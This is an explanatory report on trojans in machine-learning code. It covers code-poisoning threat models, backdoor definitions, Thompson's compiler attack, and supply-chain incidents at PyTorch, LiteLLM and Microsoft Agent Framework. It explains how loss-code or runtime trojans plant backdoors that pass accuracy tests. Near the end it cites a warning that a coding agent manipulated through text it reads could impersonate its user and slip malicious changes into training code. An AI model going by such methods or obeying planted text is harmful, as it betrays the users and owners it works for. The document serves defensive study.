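# Trojans in machine-learning source code: the threat model and how the attacks work

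## What a trojan in machine-learning code is

A trojan is malicious logic placed inside software that otherwise does its advertised job. In machine learning, that software is the code that trains, builds or runs a model. The harm often appears in the finished model rather than in the code itself, and the model may behave normally until it receives an input the attacker chose in advance. Collecting training data carefully and training on well-guarded machines doesn't help if the code that turns the data into a model computes something other than what its users believe.

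Few owners write all of that program themselves. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, describe industrial codebases for tasks such as face identification as a mixture of open-source projects with dozens of contributors, modules from commercial vendors, and proprietary code. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Backdoors*, point out that many organisations train on private data, on their own premises, and let only trusted administrators touch the pipeline. That makes attacks on the data or the training machines unlikely, but these organisations still use outside code.

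### One training step

A model is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights and usually written θ. In supervised learning, the training data are pairs of an input x, such as a photograph, and its correct label y. Training repeats a short cycle of steps over small batches of these pairs until the weights stop changing much.

1. The data loader reads a batch of pairs from storage, usually in a shuffled order that depends on a random number generator.
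2. Augmentation code makes altered versions of the inputs, for instance by flipping a photograph or adding noise, so that the model copes better with inputs outside the training set. This stage is optional.
3. The model code, which lays out the network's layers and their connections, runs the batch through the network and returns outputs (the "forward pass").
4. The loss code compares the outputs with the labels and returns one number, the loss, which measures how wrong the outputs are.
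5. The framework's differentiation code works backwards through the computational graph, its record of the operations that led from the inputs to the loss. For each weight it finds how fast the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. The full set of these rates is the gradient.
6. The optimizer moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov (2017), in *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much*, write the aim of the whole cycle as a single minimisation. In simplified notation, training looks for the weights θ that make this quantity as small as possible:

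$$\frac{L(\theta(x_1), y_1) + \dots + L(\theta(x_n), y_n)}{n} \; + \; \Omega(\theta)$$

Here θ(x) is the model's output on x, and L measures how far that output is from the label, so the fraction is the average loss over the n training examples. Ω is the regularizer, a penalty on complicated models, often just on large weights, that discourages the model from fitting its training examples too closely. Training works only by reducing this quantity, so whoever writes the code that computes it has a large influence on what the model learns.

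A small example shows that later stages of training can do little about a fault in an earlier one. Take a model with a single weight w that predicts wx, with w = 2, and one training pair, x = 3 and y = 9. The prediction is 6. With squared error, the loss is (6 − 9)² = 9 and the gradient is 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18. If the step size is 0.01, the optimizer raises w to 2.18, and the loss falls to about 6.05. Now suppose the loss code silently replaces the label 9 with 3. The loss is still (6 − 3)² = 9, so the logged value for that step is unchanged, but the gradient is +18, and the same unmodified optimizer lowers w to 1.82. Testing the model on new data would reveal tampering this crude, but the attacks in the literature leave ordinary accuracy largely unchanged.

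Before training, the pipeline splits the data into a training set and a test set. After training, it measures the model's accuracy on the test set, and perhaps the gap between training and test accuracy, and the owner accepts or rejects the model based on those figures. The test set samples the inputs the owner expects, so testing never reveals a behaviour triggered only by an unexpected input.

In practice, the stages are not always in separate files. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov looked at three popular libraries built on PyTorch, a widely used training framework. Two of these, fairseq and fast.ai, compute the loss in separate modules, but transformers computes it inside each model's forward pass. A reviewer checking the loss code in transformers therefore has to read the model code too.

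Two more pieces of software handle the model after training. A compiler translates the network into instructions for a particular kind of processor, and a runtime loads the weights, accepts inputs from users and returns outputs. If the owner runs the accuracy test before compiling, the test doesn't cover the compiled version that people use.

### Data, weights and code

An attacker can try to influence a model while it is being made by altering the training data, the weights or the code. Each requires a different kind of access.

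Data poisoning means inserting or changing training examples while leaving the code alone. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026) assumes that the attacker contributes a small set of poisoned samples and "controls nothing else", which rules out changes to the architecture, the optimizer and the training settings. Weight poisoning changes the model's parameters directly, without training. Li and colleagues describe one such attack, by Costales and colleagues, that overwrites selected weights in the memory of a running system. Code poisoning changes the program, which then carries out the attack on data the attacker may never have seen.

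The standard name for the access that code poisoning needs is "source code control", a term from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, lists it as one of six capabilities an attacker might have against a predictive model, along with others such as training data control and model control. The taxonomy defines source code control as the ability to modify the source code of the learning algorithm, "such as the random number generator or any third-party libraries", and adds that such libraries are often open source.

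Vassilev and colleagues give the random number generator as their first example. It contains nothing about models, but it typically decides the order of the data, the starting weights and the random part of augmentation. By choosing it, they make clear that the definition covers whatever code the training script calls, as well as the script itself. They also say that an attacker can mount backdoor attacks through source code control, "particularly when training is outsourced to a more powerful entity". That qualification seems too narrow, because a compromised library does the same damage on the owner's own machines.

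The word "source" also limits the definition, which read literally excludes tampering with a compiled binary while leaving the source clean. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks that resemble conventional cybersecurity attacks, including those on the platforms where AI systems run, to other taxonomies. Code trojans belong partly to that category and partly to attacks on machine learning, which may be why the document says so little about source code control but covers data poisoning at length.

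### The backdoor a trojan may leave

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a trigger is present. The trigger can be a feature of the input or some other condition. Li and colleagues describe a car's traffic-sign model that reads ordinary stop signs correctly but reads one with a yellow sticky note on it as a speed-limit sign.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov define the idea through two tasks. The main task is what the owner trains the model to do. The backdoor task is what the attacker wants when the trigger is present. Writing θ\* for the backdoored model, x for an ordinary input with correct label y, and x\* for a triggered input with the attacker's label y\*, the model must satisfy

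$$\theta^*(x) = y \qquad \text{and} \qquad \theta^*(x^*) = y^*$$

In practice, the first condition requires only that accuracy on the main task stay close to that of an honestly trained model, because no real model gets every ordinary input right. For the second condition, researchers report the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker chose.

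Li and colleagues define a backdoored model slightly differently, as one that matches a clean model's output on every untriggered input, including its mistakes, and returns one fixed result on every triggered input. The first condition arguably describes stealth better. The second is too narrow, because it excludes attacks whose result depends on the input. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov let the attacker's label vary with the input, so their definition covers a model that counts the faces in a photograph until a trigger switches it to identifying particular people.

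Both formulas describe what the model does. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) also describes the attacker's objective as a model that behaves normally without the trigger and maliciously with it, but its formal test counts a model as backdoored if at least one training example contains a trigger. This test suits attacks made through data but fits code trojans badly, because malicious code can create triggered examples in memory during training while the stored dataset stays entirely clean, leaving nothing there for an auditor to find. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attack works this way.

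Whatever the route, the trigger has to be rare, because ordinary users would notice if they kept setting it off. A trigger that appeared in a large share of ordinary inputs would also reduce accuracy on the main task, because training on the attacker's task teaches the model different answers for those inputs.

The trojan is therefore in the code and the backdoor is in the model's weights, and each can exist without the other. A trojan in training code acts during training, so the weights will still hold the backdoor even if the owner later deletes the trojan and reinstalls every library from a clean copy. Poisoned data can produce a backdoor without any trojan. Some trojans, like those of Song and colleagues, make the model carry private training data and need not cause misclassifications, and a trojan in a runtime can alter outputs without changing the weights. Reading the code can expose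 a trojan, but it cannot show that a model already trained with that code has no backdoor. Testing the model is a direct way to look for the backdoor, but the tester does not know the trigger.

The meaning of "trojan" varies in published work. The glossary of Vassilev and colleagues defines a trojan as a malicious modification to a model that changes the model's function on a signal from the attacker. The same entry lists "trojan" as a synonym for "backdoor pattern", which the glossary defines as the trigger added to an input. Their introduction describes attackers inserting trojan functionality into the components used to build AI systems, which is close to the older software meaning. Anyone comparing papers has to check which meaning each author intends.

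### From compilers to training code

The idea of hiding malicious logic in a tool so that it contaminates whatever the tool produces is older than modern machine learning. In *Multics Security Evaluation Vulnerability Analysis*, Karger and Schell (1974) considered secret entrances ("trap doors") in the compiled code of Multics, an early time-sharing operating system. These are invisible in the source code, but recompiling the source removes them. To get around this, they suggested putting the trap door in the compiler. The compiler would recognise when it was compiling a sensitive module and insert the entrance again. Because the compiler was written in the language it compiled, it could also insert this behaviour into new versions of itself. They judged this quite practical, and cheap for a foreign agent.

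Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, built such a compiler and described it in his Turing Award lecture, printed as Thompson (1984), *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He credited the idea to an Air Force document on Multics that he could no longer identify. His compiler contained two pieces of malicious logic. One recognised the source of the Unix login program and made the compiled version accept a password Thompson knew. The other recognised the source of the compiler and inserted both pieces into the compiled version. After compiling this once, he could restore the compiler's original source, and the login program would stay compromised with no trace in any source file. Thompson called the result a Trojan horse rather than a bug because the miscompilation was deliberate. He concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself".

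*Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler* (2023), which reproduces the attack from Thompson's original files, reports that it took only 99 lines of code and a 20-line script, finished by June 1975. One group inside Bell Labs ran the compiler and grew suspicious because a copying error made it bigger every time it compiled itself. A more systematic check now is to compile the suspect compiler's source with both the suspect compiler and a second, trusted one. The two resulting compilers should behave the same, and a difference is grounds for suspicion.

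A training program produces a model's weights roughly as a compiler produces a binary, and in both cases inspecting the input is not enough to establish what the output will be. Song and colleagues applied the idea of a malicious supplier to this setting in 2017. Their adversary provides the training code but never watches it run and cannot communicate with it, because the client runs it in a sealed environment. The client's data leak out through the finished model instead.

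Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov gave the name "code poisoning" to an attack that plants a backdoor by changing the code that computes the loss. The attacker never sees the resulting model. Unlike the backdoor in Thompson's compiler, the malicious code stays in the source, where inspection can find it. But in 2020, the tests that came with the three PyTorch libraries checked only the shape of the loss, not its value. *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (2025) uses the same name for a form of data poisoning, in which the training data of models that process programs contains poisoned samples of source code.

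## What the attacker must control and know

The attacker in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's work writes code that runs inside somebody else's training job and never sees the result. Other attackers in the literature have much more to work with. A company hired to train a model, for instance, sees the data and can hand back whatever weights it likes. Papers differ so much in their threat models (their assumptions about what the attacker can do and know) that a result from one often doesn't carry over to another. Most of the differences come down to five questions:

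1. Can the attacker only read the code, or also change it?
2. Which component can the attacker change?
3. What does the attacker know in advance about the training data and the model?
4. Can the attacker watch the training run or inspect the finished model?
5. Can the attacker send inputs to the model once it is in use?

Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers into three levels by how much they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data, the architecture and the hyperparameters (settings, such as the step size, that the owner fixes before training). A black-box attacker knows almost nothing about the system and may only be able to query the model. A gray-box attacker's knowledge falls between these two.

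The scale fits code trojans badly because the attacker and the trojan have different access. The attacker may know almost nothing about the victim, while the trojan runs with direct access to the data and the weights. Song and colleagues, for example, assume an adversary who never observes the code running, but whose code has unrestricted access to the data and the model during training.

### Reading the code and writing it

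Some attacks require the attacker only to read the source code, which anyone can do with an open-source framework, and to control some of the program's inputs. *Summoning Demons* (Stevens, Hong and colleagues, 2017) considers an adversary who does this to a machine-learning program without changing it. The adversary looks for existing bugs and builds inputs that exploit them, so that the program silently gives wrong answers.

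To find such bugs they adapted a fuzzer, a tool that runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and records the ones that crash it. Because a wrong answer doesn't normally crash a program, they edited their own copy of a face-detection program built on OpenCV, a widely used computer-vision library, to crash whenever it found no face. They started the fuzzer on a portrait, and after 10.1 million variations it produced an image that Google Photos displays properly but OpenCV renders wrongly, so the program misses the face. Rendering the file with a second library and comparing the pictures would expose this trick.

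They also found a bug in Malheur, a program that sorts malware reports into families. A corrupted archive file could overwrite the table of features that Malheur keeps in memory, including entries for files that other people had submitted. An attacker who only poisons data can't do this, because they control only the samples they poison. Stevens and colleagues switched off a standard memory protection for the demonstration, so a real attacker would also need a way around it.

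They found seven bugs across OpenCV, Malheur, the scikit-learn library and an archive-reading library, and could exploit six of them. Three received CVE numbers, the public identifiers for security flaws, because they let an attacker run code or crash the program. The bugs that only skewed the program's answers received none, and maintainers marked many of them WONTFIX. A trojan that only shifts a model's answers may look like the same kind of low-priority fault.

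A trojan requires write access to the source code or the released package. An attacker who can only read the code has to exploit an existing bug by getting a malformed input to the program, and the attack stops working once the maintainers fix the bug. An attacker with write access chooses the behaviour and doesn't have to supply any input during training. Unlike reading, though, writing leaves evidence, because the malicious change is in the code or package, where a reviewer can find it.

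### The blind, code-only attacker

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attacker can change only the code that computes the loss in some codebase. The attacker knows the task, the possible model architectures and the general domain of the data, but not the specific training data, the hyperparameters or the resulting model. They call the attack "blind" because the attacker doesn't see the training data, the training run or any of its output.

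The attacker needs little detail to know the "general domain" of the data. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note that white pixels make a poor trigger for photographs of the Arctic, so the attacker has to know that the pictures show snow, but not which pictures they are. To make a model call every triggered image a hen, the attacker also needs the label for "hen". More ambitious backdoors require more information. If a face-counting model is to identify four particular people, the attack code needs the right identity for each training photograph, which it must get from the image's metadata or by running its own classifier. The attacker must therefore know that suitable metadata exists or supply a classifier that already recognises those people.

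The attacker doesn't control the optimizer either. The malicious code can compute gradients but can't apply them to the weights, so it can influence training only through the loss value it returns. This makes it hard to balance the main task against the backdoor task, and if the balance is wrong, the model fails to learn one of them. An attacker who controls training can try several weightings and keep the best one, but a blind attacker can't measure the accuracy of the resulting models or adjust the weighting after releasing the code. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov solve this problem by having the code compute the weighting during training.

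Their proposed defence compares the computational graph at every training step with a trusted copy. They again assume that the attacker can neither tamper with the graph nor reach the optimizer. Someone who maintains the training framework might be able to do both, and the defence would then provide much less assurance.

Chen and Pattabiraman (2024), in *A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models*, study another blind attacker, who can change the model's structure as well as the loss code but can only query the finished model. This attacker wants to learn whether particular records were in the training set. The paper assumes the attacker already has those records and other samples from the same distribution, which is far more than Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attacker needs. "Blind" means only that the attacker can't watch training, so a blind attacker may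 still know something about the data beforehand.

Researchers also assume a blind attacker partly to make the problem harder. Song and colleagues assume an isolated training environment because otherwise the adversary could send the data out over the network. On a machine with an open connection, the same write access would allow much more than planting a backdoor, although network monitoring might then reveal the attack. Studying the blind attacker therefore shows what remains possible after the owner has isolated the machine.

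### Whether the blind attacker is weaker

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe their attacker as weaker than one who poisons or trojans the model directly, because of this blindness. In *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) compare six routes for planting a backdoor and write that code poisoning has the "weakest attack assumption" while potentially reaching the most victims.

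*BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, classifies the blind attack differently. It separates attackers who can manipulate only the training data from those who also control the training process, and it puts this attack in the second group. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), a survey of defences, similarly separates data poisoning from outsourced training, where the adversary has full control. Neither scheme has a category that naturally fits an attacker who writes one component and never sees it run.

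A blind attacker is indeed weaker than one who controls training. The attacker who controls training could run the same code, and could also tune it, test the model and start again if the backdoor failed. The blind attacker gets one attempt per release and no feedback.

The attacker seems weak in knowledge and feedback, but the attack isn't weak, because the code has a lot of influence over what the model learns. This influence may explain how *BackdoorBench* classifies the attack. The code can add the backdoor objective to every batch, whereas poisoned samples affect only the batches they appear in. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested their attack against gradient shaping, a defence that limits the influence of unusual examples by capping the gradients and adding noise. At a setting strong enough to mitigate poisoning of 1% of the training set, the attack still reached 99% accuracy on the backdoor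 task.

I would not extend the claim to ordinary data poisoning, as Gao and colleagues do.

 

A data poisoner needs no write access to code and may be anyone who can get a picture into a public dataset. Poisoning the data is easier when the owner collects images from the web but reviews every library, while poisoning the code is easier when the owner trains on private records with whatever libraries are popular. Gao and colleagues' claim about the number of victims is better supported, because one change to a shared library can reach everyone who trains with it.

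### Outsourced and in-house training

Outsourced training, the case that Vassilev and colleagues single out for source code control, puts the attacker in the best position on most of the five questions. In the threat model of *BadNets* (2017), an early paper on backdoors in neural networks, the hired trainer can add samples to the training data and change settings such as the learning rate and the batch size. The trainer sees everything except the validation set, which the user holds back to check the model's accuracy.

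Accuracy tests don't detect backdoors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a loan classifier. The company may have built the classifier so that a slight change to any applicant's profile gets the loan approved. The bank receives only the model, so it cannot review the training code either.

Sometimes one party supplies the code and another operates the machines. *Robust Membership Encoding* (2019) describes marketplaces where developers sell training code and the platform runs it on the customer's data, without the customer knowing what the code computed. Song and colleagues add that such programs need not be open source, and that a platform may cut them off from the internet. The developer is then blind even though the customer has outsourced training, because the platform runs the training.

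Teams that train models in-house don't rely on a hired trainer, but they still use outside code, and they may be less likely to look for a backdoor. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov observe that the defences available in 2020 addressed untrusted data or untrusted trainers, so people who trained their own models on trusted data had no reason to use them. Attackers do have the most power when training is outsourced, but focusing on outsourcing overlooks the in-house teams that are also exposed.

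### Five attacker positions

The table applies the five questions to five positions. The entries describe typical access, which varies between organisations. The row for the insider, an employee who works on the training code, is based on what that job usually involves, not on a published experiment.

| Position | Read or write | Component within reach | Advance knowledge | View of the run or model | Inputs to the deployed model |
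|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | Both, for in-house code | Potentially any stage, subject to review | Task, architecture, settings and often the data | Often both | Often |
| Dependency maintainer | Writes the package; reads the owner's code only if it is public | Whatever the package does, such as loss or augmentation | Task, likely architectures, general domain | Neither, unless the owner releases the model | Only if outsiders can use the model |
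| Hired training provider | Both, for the whole training program | All of training | Nearly everything except the client's validation set | Both | Depends on how the client deploys the model |
| Publisher of model code | Both, for the published code | Model structure, or the code that loads and runs the model | The published model, but not the user's own data | The published model, but not the user's run | Only if outsiders can use the model |
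| Runtime-extension author | Writes the extension; reads the runtime if it is open source | Values that pass through the extension | The runtime, but no particular victim | The extension reads live values; its author sees only what the owner releases | Only if outsiders can use the model |

The publisher of model code can attack without altering the training or the weights. In the threat model of *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), a malicious developer takes a harmless model, changes the wrapper code around it and uploads the bundle to a public platform, where users mistake it for an official release. Users could find the change by comparing the wrapper with the official one, but not by comparing the weights, which are identical to the originals.

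*(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who writes a runtime extension, an add-on that plugs into the software that executes the model and often promises to speed it up. Before a victim installs the extension, the attacker knows the runtime's public source code but nothing about the victim's weights, architecture, data or hyperparameters. Once installed, the extension can read and change numbers as the model computes them, though how many it can reach depends on the framework. An extension to ONNX Runtime's training engine can reach gradients and weights just before the optimizer uses them, while a plugin for TensorRT, which runs finished models, receives only the inputs to its own operation.

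Rahaman and colleagues contrast this with the blind attacker, who commits code and "waits for it to be merged". The ONNX Runtime extension can write to the gradients and weights directly, while the blind attacker's code can't. But Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's blind attack can react to the live state of training, although Rahaman and colleagues write that earlier attacks can't. Its code recalculates its weighting from the current gradients, and it can wait until the loss shows that training has nearly converged.

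The two main attacks described by Rahaman and colleagues also need a second participant, who shares a secret with the extension in advance and sees only what the public can see, either the released weights or the answers to queries. To strengthen a backdoor, this participant must also get a few marked samples into the training data. The extension is powerful, but the whole attack requires control of code, some control of data, and access to the deployed model.

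### Demanding and routine assumptions

Several of these assumptions are easy for an attacker to meet. The source of the popular frameworks is public, and an attacker can often infer the task and the likely architectures from a library's purpose. It's also common to assume that users run code they haven't read. Chen and Pattabiraman cite a survey by Liu and colleagues in which, on average, more than 64% of participants admitted to using external code without inspecting it by hand. That supports the assumption for ordinary users, but it is weaker evidence about a large company with a security team.

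Write access is the hardest requirement to meet for anyone who doesn't already have it. An outsider has to get a change accepted, compromise a package or persuade people to install a new one, and the victim then has to train with the affected version before anyone notices. Insiders and established maintainers can already make changes, but they have to get them past review. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov put the attack code into the codebase themselves, so their results show what such code can do but not how often an attacker would succeed in placing it.

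Access to the deployed model may be hard or trivial to get, depending on the trigger. To use a pixel pattern, the attacker has to alter an image before the model receives it, which is difficult if the images come from a secured camera. Backdoor attacks don't always require control of test inputs, although Vassilev and colleagues treat it as a requirement. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov built a sentiment model that rates any film review mentioning a chosen name as positive, so a stranger who writes that name sets off the backdoor and the attacker never has to send the model anything.

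## How malicious code gets into a machine-learning codebase

In reported incidents, malicious code has entered machine-learning projects by three routes. An employee or intern who already has access to the codebase can insert it. An outsider can publish a malicious package that the victim's software fetches by mistake, or steal the account that a genuine project uses to release its software.

Both outside routes depend on how software reaches a training machine. A project lists the outside packages it needs, called its dependencies, which have dependencies of their own, and an installer downloads them all. For Python, the language of most machine-learning code, the installer is usually pip and the usual source is the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public collection to which anyone can upload. Pip normally takes the newest release of a package unless the project has "pinned" it by naming one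 exact version. A malicious release can therefore reach a machine within minutes, without any decision by the machine's operator.

### Insiders

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, accuses a former doctoral intern of tampering with an internal model-training project in June and July 2024. The intern has repeatedly denied involvement, according to TechNode.

ByteDance dismissed the intern that August and confirmed the dismissal in October, after rumours had spread on Chinese social media. Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, reports that the posts described a trainee who injected code into a group of GPU computers (the machines that do most training), altered parameters and caused up to $10 million in damage. ByteDance confirmed that an intern had interfered with training tasks, but called reports of 8,000 affected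 GPUs and losses in the tens of millions of dollars "seriously exaggerated". It said that its commercial projects and large models were not affected.

By late November, ByteDance had sued the intern in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. According to a Chinese legal newspaper cited by Mo and Goh of Reuters, ByteDance alleged in an internal memo that the sabotage involved "code manipulation and unauthorized modifications". ByteDance says the intern was unhappy about how the company allocated resources, and that the interference affected only one research project. Legal experts cited by TechNode think the sum matches the company's direct losses, including wasted computing power. If they are right, the rumoured losses were several times too high.

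None of these reports explains how ByteDance noticed the problem or which part of the code the intern allegedly changed. They describe disruption, in which training fails or wastes computing time, and don't suggest that there was a trigger or a backdoor. Disruption is easier to notice than a successful backdoor, because failed training runs give a team an immediate reason to look at its code. If ByteDance's account is accurate, the case still shows that even an intern had enough access to interfere with a large company's training code over two months.

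### Confused dependencies

In December 2022, someone exploited the way pip chooses between two packages with the same name to attack the "nightly" version of PyTorch, an experimental build for people who want the newest features. On Linux, that build needed a package called torchtriton, which the PyTorch project kept on its own package index rather than on PyPI.

The attacker registered the name torchtriton on PyPI and uploaded a malicious package under it. When users installed the nightly version, pip found the name in both places and chose the PyPI copy because PyPI took precedence, according to PyTorch's account of the incident. Security researchers call this dependency confusion, where the installer fetches an attacker's package from a public index instead of the intended package of the same name. The PyTorch users typed everything correctly, so this differs from typosquatting, where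 the attacker picks a name close to a popular one and waits for somebody to mistype it.

The malicious package was available to users of PyTorch's nightly builds from 25 to 30 December. It contained a program that collected the machine's environment variables (settings that often include passwords), the user's SSH keys (files that give access to other machines) and up to 1,000 files from the home directory. The program sent these to an outside server. PyTorch learned of the package on the afternoon of 30 December, but did not say from whom in its account. According to the security company Wiz (2022), the package's creator denied any malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data, but the victims cannot check either statement.

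More than 2,300 developers downloaded the package in the week to 1 January, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Fewer probably lost data, because the malicious program ran only when code imported the triton package, which PyTorch did not do by default. Anyone on the stable version of PyTorch was safe.

PyTorch renamed its dependency and registered a harmless placeholder under the new name on PyPI so that nobody else could claim it. This protects only that name. An organisation that keeps training packages on a private index and also lets pip install from PyPI may be open to the same attack through every internal package name that an outsider can guess or find in a public file. Checking where each installed package came from would reveal the substitution.

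### Hijacked release accounts

Users have a harder time spotting malicious code when an attacker takes over a genuine project's release process, because the package has the right name and comes from the right publisher. This happened twice in 2026 to LiteLLM, a library that gives programs a single interface to many companies' language models.

The first attack began in Trivy, a security tool that scans software for known weaknesses. LiteLLM ran it automatically while building new releases. In March 2026 a criminal group known as TeamPCP compromised Trivy. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* quotes Trivy's maker, Aqua, as saying that it had changed its credentials after an earlier breach but had not revoked all the old ones at once, so the attacker may have used an old one that still worked to copy the new ones.

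*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), written by LiteLLM's founders, describes what happened next. LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy, so its build system picked up the compromised version. Every step of the build shared one environment, which held the long-lived passwords for publishing releases, so the scanner could read them even though it didn't need them. The attackers used those passwords to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI on 24 March, bypassing the project's normal release process.

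The first version ran its malicious code when a program loaded part of LiteLLM. The second ran it whenever Python started, even if nobody used LiteLLM. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists what the code searched for, including cloud credentials, SSH keys and database passwords. The code sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. PyPI blocked both versions after about 40 minutes.

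A bug in the malicious code led to its discovery. Callum McMahon, a researcher at the company FutureSearch, saw his machine run out of memory shortly after Python started and traced the problem to LiteLLM. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that the malicious code launched a new Python process, which ran the malicious code again, in an endless loop. Without this bug, the two versions might have stayed available for longer.

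Forty minutes was enough to do a lot of harm. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that in August the security company Hudson Rock linked a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Amazon's cloud business, Samsung and Cisco. These links show exposure but don't prove that the thieves used anything they took from those companies.

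#### The October attack on LiteLLM

After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, the project signed its container images (ready-to-run bundles of software) and allowed only one account, tied to a particular office laptop, to publish. LiteLLM still released a malicious version, 1.107.0, on 21 October.

The cause was a master key that someone at the company accidentally put in a public code repository on 27 May. Staff noticed and marked the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. On 10 October, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), an attacker used the key to enter an internal system and took an access token for GitHub, the site where LiteLLM keeps its code. The token belonged to an owner of the organisation's GitHub account and had no limits on what it could do. The attacker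 used it to obtain two engineers' tokens as well.

That week, LiteLLM had also weakened its own rule to get bug fixes out faster, letting any two engineers start and approve a release without the office laptop. The attacker first pointed the release system at a copy of the code in a repository called Berri-AI/litellm (the genuine one is BerriAI/litellm), then used one engineer's token to start the release and another's to approve it. The attack combined stolen accounts with a look-alike name that got past an automated system rather than a person.

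The malicious version ran every time Python started, as one of the March versions had. It stole cloud and developer credentials, browser logins and the login files of AI coding tools, and it could load other programs from outside. A researcher at the security company Upwind reported it 27 minutes after it appeared. PyPI took another 77 minutes to block it, and some container images stayed available for about an hour after that.

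Early coverage gives a different explanation of how the attacker got the tokens. LiteLLM at first believed that the attacker had copied them from the logs of an internal deployment. LiteLLM (2026) later warned that some of these early beliefs were inaccurate or incomplete, and said that its 23 October account, which describes the leaked master key, is the authoritative one.

The malicious code did not appear in the official public source in either attack. Someone who read LiteLLM's code on GitHub before installing the package would have found nothing wrong, much as in Thompson's compiler attack. Comparing the published package with the public source would have exposed both attacks. After March, LiteLLM made this comparison for its older releases and found no tampering. Checking the signature would not have exposed the October attack, because the project's own release system had signed the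 malicious build.

#### Microsoft's Agent Framework

On 17 November 2026, two malicious versions of Agent Framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents, appeared on PyPI. AI agents are programs in which a language model carries out tasks with some independence. Both versions came from the genuine Microsoft publisher. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) credits the security companies StepSecurity, OX Security and Socket with catching them. The attacker uploaded the second version after PyPI had blocked the first, so the block had not removed the attacker's ability to publish.

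The framework kept working normally while the malicious code searched in the background for stored passwords and tokens, including those for Hugging Face, a site where people share models and datasets. The code also requested new tokens from cloud services, though StepSecurity cautions that nobody has confirmed whether any service issued them. If one did, changing the stored passwords would not be enough, because the thief would hold working tokens that the owner had never seen.

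KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) puts the total exposure at 45 minutes and notes that Microsoft had not explained how the hijacking happened by 22 November. Researchers suspect that someone gained access to an account with publishing permission, according to Infobae's *Una herramienta de Microsoft escondía malware capaz de robar claves de GitHub* (2026). Microsoft also took the framework's code repository offline, which Taylor (2026) called a necessary precaution in *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update*.

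IT-Administrator's *Microsoft-Paket auf PyPI stiehlt Zugangsdaten* states that lock files, which record the exact version of every package a project uses, would not have protected anyone, because the publisher was genuine. That seems wrong for existing projects, since a project locked to the last clean version would have kept installing it. Pinning exact versions did protect users of LiteLLM's official container image in March. Pinning fails when somebody updates the lock file while the newest release is malicious.

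#### How far a short exposure reaches

PyPI blocked all of these hijacked releases within two hours, but the number of people who could have installed them varied widely with each project's popularity. The last column below gives rough estimates, which assume that each project's usual downloads are spread evenly over time. The download counts come from Help Net Security for LiteLLM in October and for Microsoft, and from ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* for March.

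| Release | Time on PyPI | Project's usual downloads | Downloads in that time at the usual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | About 40 minutes | More than 95 million a month | About 88,000 |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | 104 minutes | About 23 million a week | About 237,000 |
| Microsoft Agent Framework, November 2026 | About 45 minutes | 192,534 a month | About 200 |

These figures overstate the number of victims, because many downloads come from automated systems that install the same package repeatedly, and projects pinned to older versions keep downloading those. But blocking a package on PyPI doesn't remove it from machines that already have it. For a trojan in training code, this matters more than how long the package was available. A team that set up its machines during those 40 minutes could keep training with the malicious version for months if nobody told it to rebuild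 them.

### AI agents as authors of code

AI coding agents, which write changes and submit them to a project, give an attacker another way in. The GitHub token that the attacker stole from LiteLLM in October was meant to let the company's agents submit changes for review. That job needs little authority, but the token carried an owner's full powers, so a thief could bypass both the agents and the review. The agents did nothing wrong in this case, but an agent could also be the source of a malicious change. The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026) reports that, after the March attack, the Nvidia researcher Jim Fan warned that an attacker could manipulate an agent through any text file it reads, and that a compromised agent could impersonate its user. LiteLLM's case does not test this prediction. Such an agent would resemble an insider, with legitimate access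 and a plausible reason to edit the training code. The account submitting its changes would look normal, so reviewers would have to judge them by what the code does.

### Stolen credentials and untouched models

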